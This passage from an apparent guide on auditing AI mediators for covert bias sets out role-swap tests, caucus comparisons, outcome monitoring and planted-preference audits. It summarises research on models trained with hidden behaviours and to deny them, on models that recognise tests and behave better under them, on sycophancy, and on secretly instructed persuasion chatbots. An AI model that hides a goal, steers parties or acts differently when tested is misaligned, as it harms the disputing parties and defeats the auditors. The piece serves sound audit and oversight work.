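Simulated parties make it practical to test a mediator on 1,570 disputes. Chen and colleagues built their simulator partly because privacy rules limit research on real mediation. But running one dispute 1,570 times shows only what the mediator does in that dispute. A better design is to write a few hundred different disputes, run each a few times, and check the most suspicious results with real people.

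The auditor should compare the spread of settlements and the impasse rate as well as the averages. If builders who claim always get $4,000, while homeowners who claim get $3,200 half the time and $4,800 the other half, the averages are equal but only the homeowners face a gamble. The impasse rate can also differ between the two versions even when the settlement amounts don't.

### Step 4: Compare what each party heard in caucus

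Comparing prices can miss a mediator that misleads both parties. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gives the builder a 60% chance of winning the $6,000. A trial would cost the builder $1,200 and the homeowner $1,400 in expense and trouble. Both believe what the mediator tells them about the builder's chances.

| Builder hears | Homeowner hears | Bargaining range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
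| 60% | 60% | $2,400–$5,000 | $3,700 |
| 75% | 75% | $3,300–$5,900 | $4,600 |
| 45% | 75% | $1,500–$5,900 | $3,700 |
| 85% | 40% | None | – |

A mediator that tells both parties the builder has a 75% chance of winning is consistent but favours the builder, and only the settlement price reveals the bias. One that tells the builder 45% and the homeowner 75% frightens both into settling. Because the midpoint doesn't move, an auditor would have to read both caucuses to notice. One that tells the builder 85% and the homeowner 40% makes both too optimistic and causes an impasse.

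Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured this kind of flattery outside mediation. They took 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each with a version told from the other person's side. Clearing both narrators of the same conflict is a contradiction. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of the conflicts when accessed through its developer interface and in 43% when accessed through its consumer app. But on most of the study's other measures, the four companies' consumer apps were more flattering than their developer versions.

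An auditor has to test the product that the parties will use, with its real instructions, and not just the underlying model. Betley and colleagues found that the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer app often greatly reduced the bias in Claude's estimates.

The auditor can apply the same approach to caucuses by listing every risk and option the mediator raises with each party, along with everything it says about the parties' chances in court, then comparing the two lists. Some differences are innocent, such as when the mediator discusses the cost of a trial only with the homeowner because only the homeowner asked. In simulated disputes, the auditor can prevent this by having both parties ask the same questions.

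Marking thousands of statements by hand is slow, but a language model that does it may have its own biases. Hale and Gratch warn that models' labels for emotions and statements may reflect an overly Western view. Klem and Peters had two people check a sample of their automated scores without knowing which model had written each answer, and an auditor should do the same.

### Step 5: Let the parties correct the mediator's view of them

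A mediator can favour one side because it misunderstands the other. It might treat a low price as a homeowner's main concern when the homeowner would gladly pay more to have the shower working by the weekend.

As Tessler and colleagues suggest for the Habermas Machine, the mediator could let each party privately correct its summary of what they want before it proposes anything. It could also ask questions when a party's wishes are unclear. The audit can use the corrections too. If 10% of builders and 30% of homeowners have to correct their summaries, the mediator summarizes builders' wishes more accurately, and its proposals probably suit builders better too.

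People won't notice every mistake, so the auditor should also check the summaries in role-plays. Yang and Nyarko's participants had confidential instructions that the AI never saw. Comparing such instructions with the AI's summary of each person would show what the AI missed.

A mediator could also show an accurate summary and then ignore it. To check for this, the auditor can reverse one preference in a random half of the disputes and see whether the proposals change. Parties may also abuse the corrections. For example, the homeowner might "correct" a limit of $5,000 to $4,000. It seems safer to ask parties to correct their priorities than the amount they would pay, though they can exaggerate their priorities too.

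### Step 6: Monitor real outcomes by type of party

Once the mediator is in use, the operator or the court should record each outcome and the type of party on each side. Nobody knows the parties' true limits in real disputes, so the main measure has to be the share of the claim the claimant receives, as in LaFree and Rack's Albuquerque study. The record should also include impasses, payment dates, and who took on extra work.

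One group may recover more than another because it brings stronger claims, so a gap between groups doesn't prove steering. A court with two mediators, or two versions of one, can assign disputes to them at random and compare the gaps. Suppose the share of their claims that builders recover is 10 percentage points higher than homeowners' with one mediator, and 3 points higher with the other. Random assignment should make the claims about equally strong for both mediators, so claim strength can't easily explain the 7-point difference. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the court would need about 256 builders' claims and 256 homeowners' claims with each mediator to detect a difference this large. It would probably need more in practice, because real outcomes are likely to vary more.

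Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a court tests each month's figures separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year even if the mediator is fair. It should set a stricter threshold for each check or test several months' figures together.

Complaints from the parties are worth collecting because they may be informative, but they will be rare, so the court can conclude very little from a lack of them. When the chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment hid its attempts at persuasion, few shoppers noticed any bias. Those who did often identified it correctly, since 68% of the books they named were sponsored.

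### Planting mediators with a hidden preference

An audit may find nothing because the mediator is fair or because the audit is too weak to detect steering. To measure how good the audit is, someone other than the auditor can build a set of mediators and give some of them a hidden preference. The auditor then tests them all without knowing which are which. The hit rate is the share of mediators with a hidden preference that the auditor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary mediators that the auditor wrongly flags.

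Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have already done part of this with general-purpose models. In *AuditBench*, they trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. A second AI then questioned each model, made ten guesses about what it was hiding, and scored a hit if any guess was right.

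The investigating AI succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the most effective tool, which gave the audited model many unfinished texts to continue. On the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22% across all the tools.

One of the behaviours closely resembles that of a mediator that favours a particular kind of client. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When the investigating AI had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigating AI found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor running role-swap tests has the same difficulty as one relying on ordinary questioning, because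 if a mediator favours members of a trade association, a swap will reveal it only if someone thinks of mentioning membership.

These results are more informative about hits than about false alarms. Every model had something to hide, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. One method meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigating AI after false leads. An audit of mediators therefore needs to include many that don't covertly steer, some of them with harmless quirks such as long-windedness.

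People have had mixed success at the same task. In one earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. In another, talking to the models wasn't enough to identify which were deliberately underperforming. They caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

A simple way to plant a preference in a mediator is to give it secret instructions, as Salvi and colleagues did with their chatbots. Training the mediator to have the preference is harder but probably more realistic. The preferences should vary in size, because an audit that detects a 35-point bias may miss a 5-point one.

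The set also needs to be large. If the auditor catches 16 of 20 planted mediators and wrongly accuses 1 of 20 ordinary ones, the observed hit rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The observed false-alarm rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%.

### Why most accusations may be wrong

Even a good test can flag more innocent mediators than guilty ones if steering is rare. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 mediators, 20 of which steer. If the test catches 80% of those that steer and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 16 mediators that steer and 49 that don't.

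| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not steering | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The test flags 65 mediators, but only 16 of them, about a quarter, are covertly steering. A pass is much more reliable than a flag, since only 4 of the 935 mediators that pass are steering.

The share of flagged mediators that are actually steering depends heavily on the test's false-alarm rate. It would be 62% if that rate were really 1%, but only 6% if the rate were 24%. It also depends on what share of all mediators steer, which nobody knows. If 20% of them did, four-fifths of those flagged would be steering.

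A flagged mediator should therefore get a second test with new disputes before any ban. If the second test has the same error rates, about 13 of the 16 steering mediators would fail again but only 2 or 3 of the 49 innocent ones, so about 84% of those that failed twice would be steering. This works only if the false alarms came from chance. If a harmless habit triggers the test, a mediator with that habit will probably fail both times. Requiring two failures also lets more steering mediators through, since only 64% of them would fail both tests.

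### What the tests miss

A role-swap test won't detect a mediator that steers toward a settlement whatever the terms, because it treats both parties equally badly. The auditor can look for this behavior in role-plays where no deal falls within both parties' limits, which should usually end in an impasse. If many participants sign anyway, comparing the mediator's private sessions with each party may show how it pushed them past their limits.

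Steering can also benefit someone outside the dispute. Suppose the mediator always suggests the same firm to inspect the tiles, and the firm pays the mediator's operator for each referral. Neither party gains an advantage over the other, and the price may be fair. To test for this, the auditor also has to vary the outsiders, such as which inspection firms operate in the area, and check whether the mediator recommends one more often than its prices and quality justify.

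A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether conversations came from tests or real use. Shown one of each, they would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from each of the three big American developers, the newest was the best at this.

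A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same. But it also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, telling models that a question was part of an evaluation reduced their bias on average. An auditor should therefore make the test disputes as realistic as possible, with typing errors and missing documents, and compare the results with the real outcomes from step 6. If a mediator looks fair in tests but produces a persistent gap in real disputes, the auditor should examine it more closely.

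### Who should run the audit and see the records

Confidentiality leaves one last gap in the tests. Salvi and colleagues note that it is hard to audit such systems without access to their objectives and records. But those records can include what the parties said in confidence. The builder admitted to a $3,000 limit only because the mediator promised to keep it private.

Copying the records for an audit is also risky. In *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, Kim warns that companies that put settlement proposals into unvetted AI tools may lose control of their data and accidentally waive the confidentiality of their communications with lawyers. An auditor who fed records of real caucuses into another company's model to look for bias would create the same risks.

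Most of the audit doesn't need these records. The role swaps, the repeated disputes and the caucus comparison can use invented parties, who have no secrets to protect. Monitoring real disputes requires the outcomes and the types of party, but not transcripts. Even those details can identify people in a small town with only one builder, so the court should publish totals only for larger groups. If the figures look suspicious, the auditor can ask both parties in a sample of disputes for permission to read their caucus transcripts on the operator's computers, so that no copies leave. The people who agree may not be typical, so the sample is better for learning how a mediator steers than for estimating how often it does.

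The operator is the easiest choice of auditor, because it has the records and can test every change before release. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, and could train the mediator on the test disputes until it passed. The parties lack the records, since each sees only its own side of one dispute. An independent auditor seems best, as long as the operator doesn't choose it and never sees the test disputes. The court or regulator that allows the mediator to operate could appoint the auditor and charge the operator for the work.

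Independence matters more when one party chooses the mediator. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* points out that a company could write into its contracts whichever version of a model tends to rule in its favour. It is about arbitration, but a building firm could choose its mediator the same way. The firm could run its own role-swap tests, find a version that gives builders an extra five points, and name that version in every contract, without giving the mediator any secret instructions. Publishing audit results by type of party would let homeowners see that advantage before they sign.

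According to the article, developers update models on a schedule the parties don't control. An audit covers only the version and instructions the auditor tested, so the operator should rerun the role-swap tests after every change and tell the parties which version mediated their dispute.
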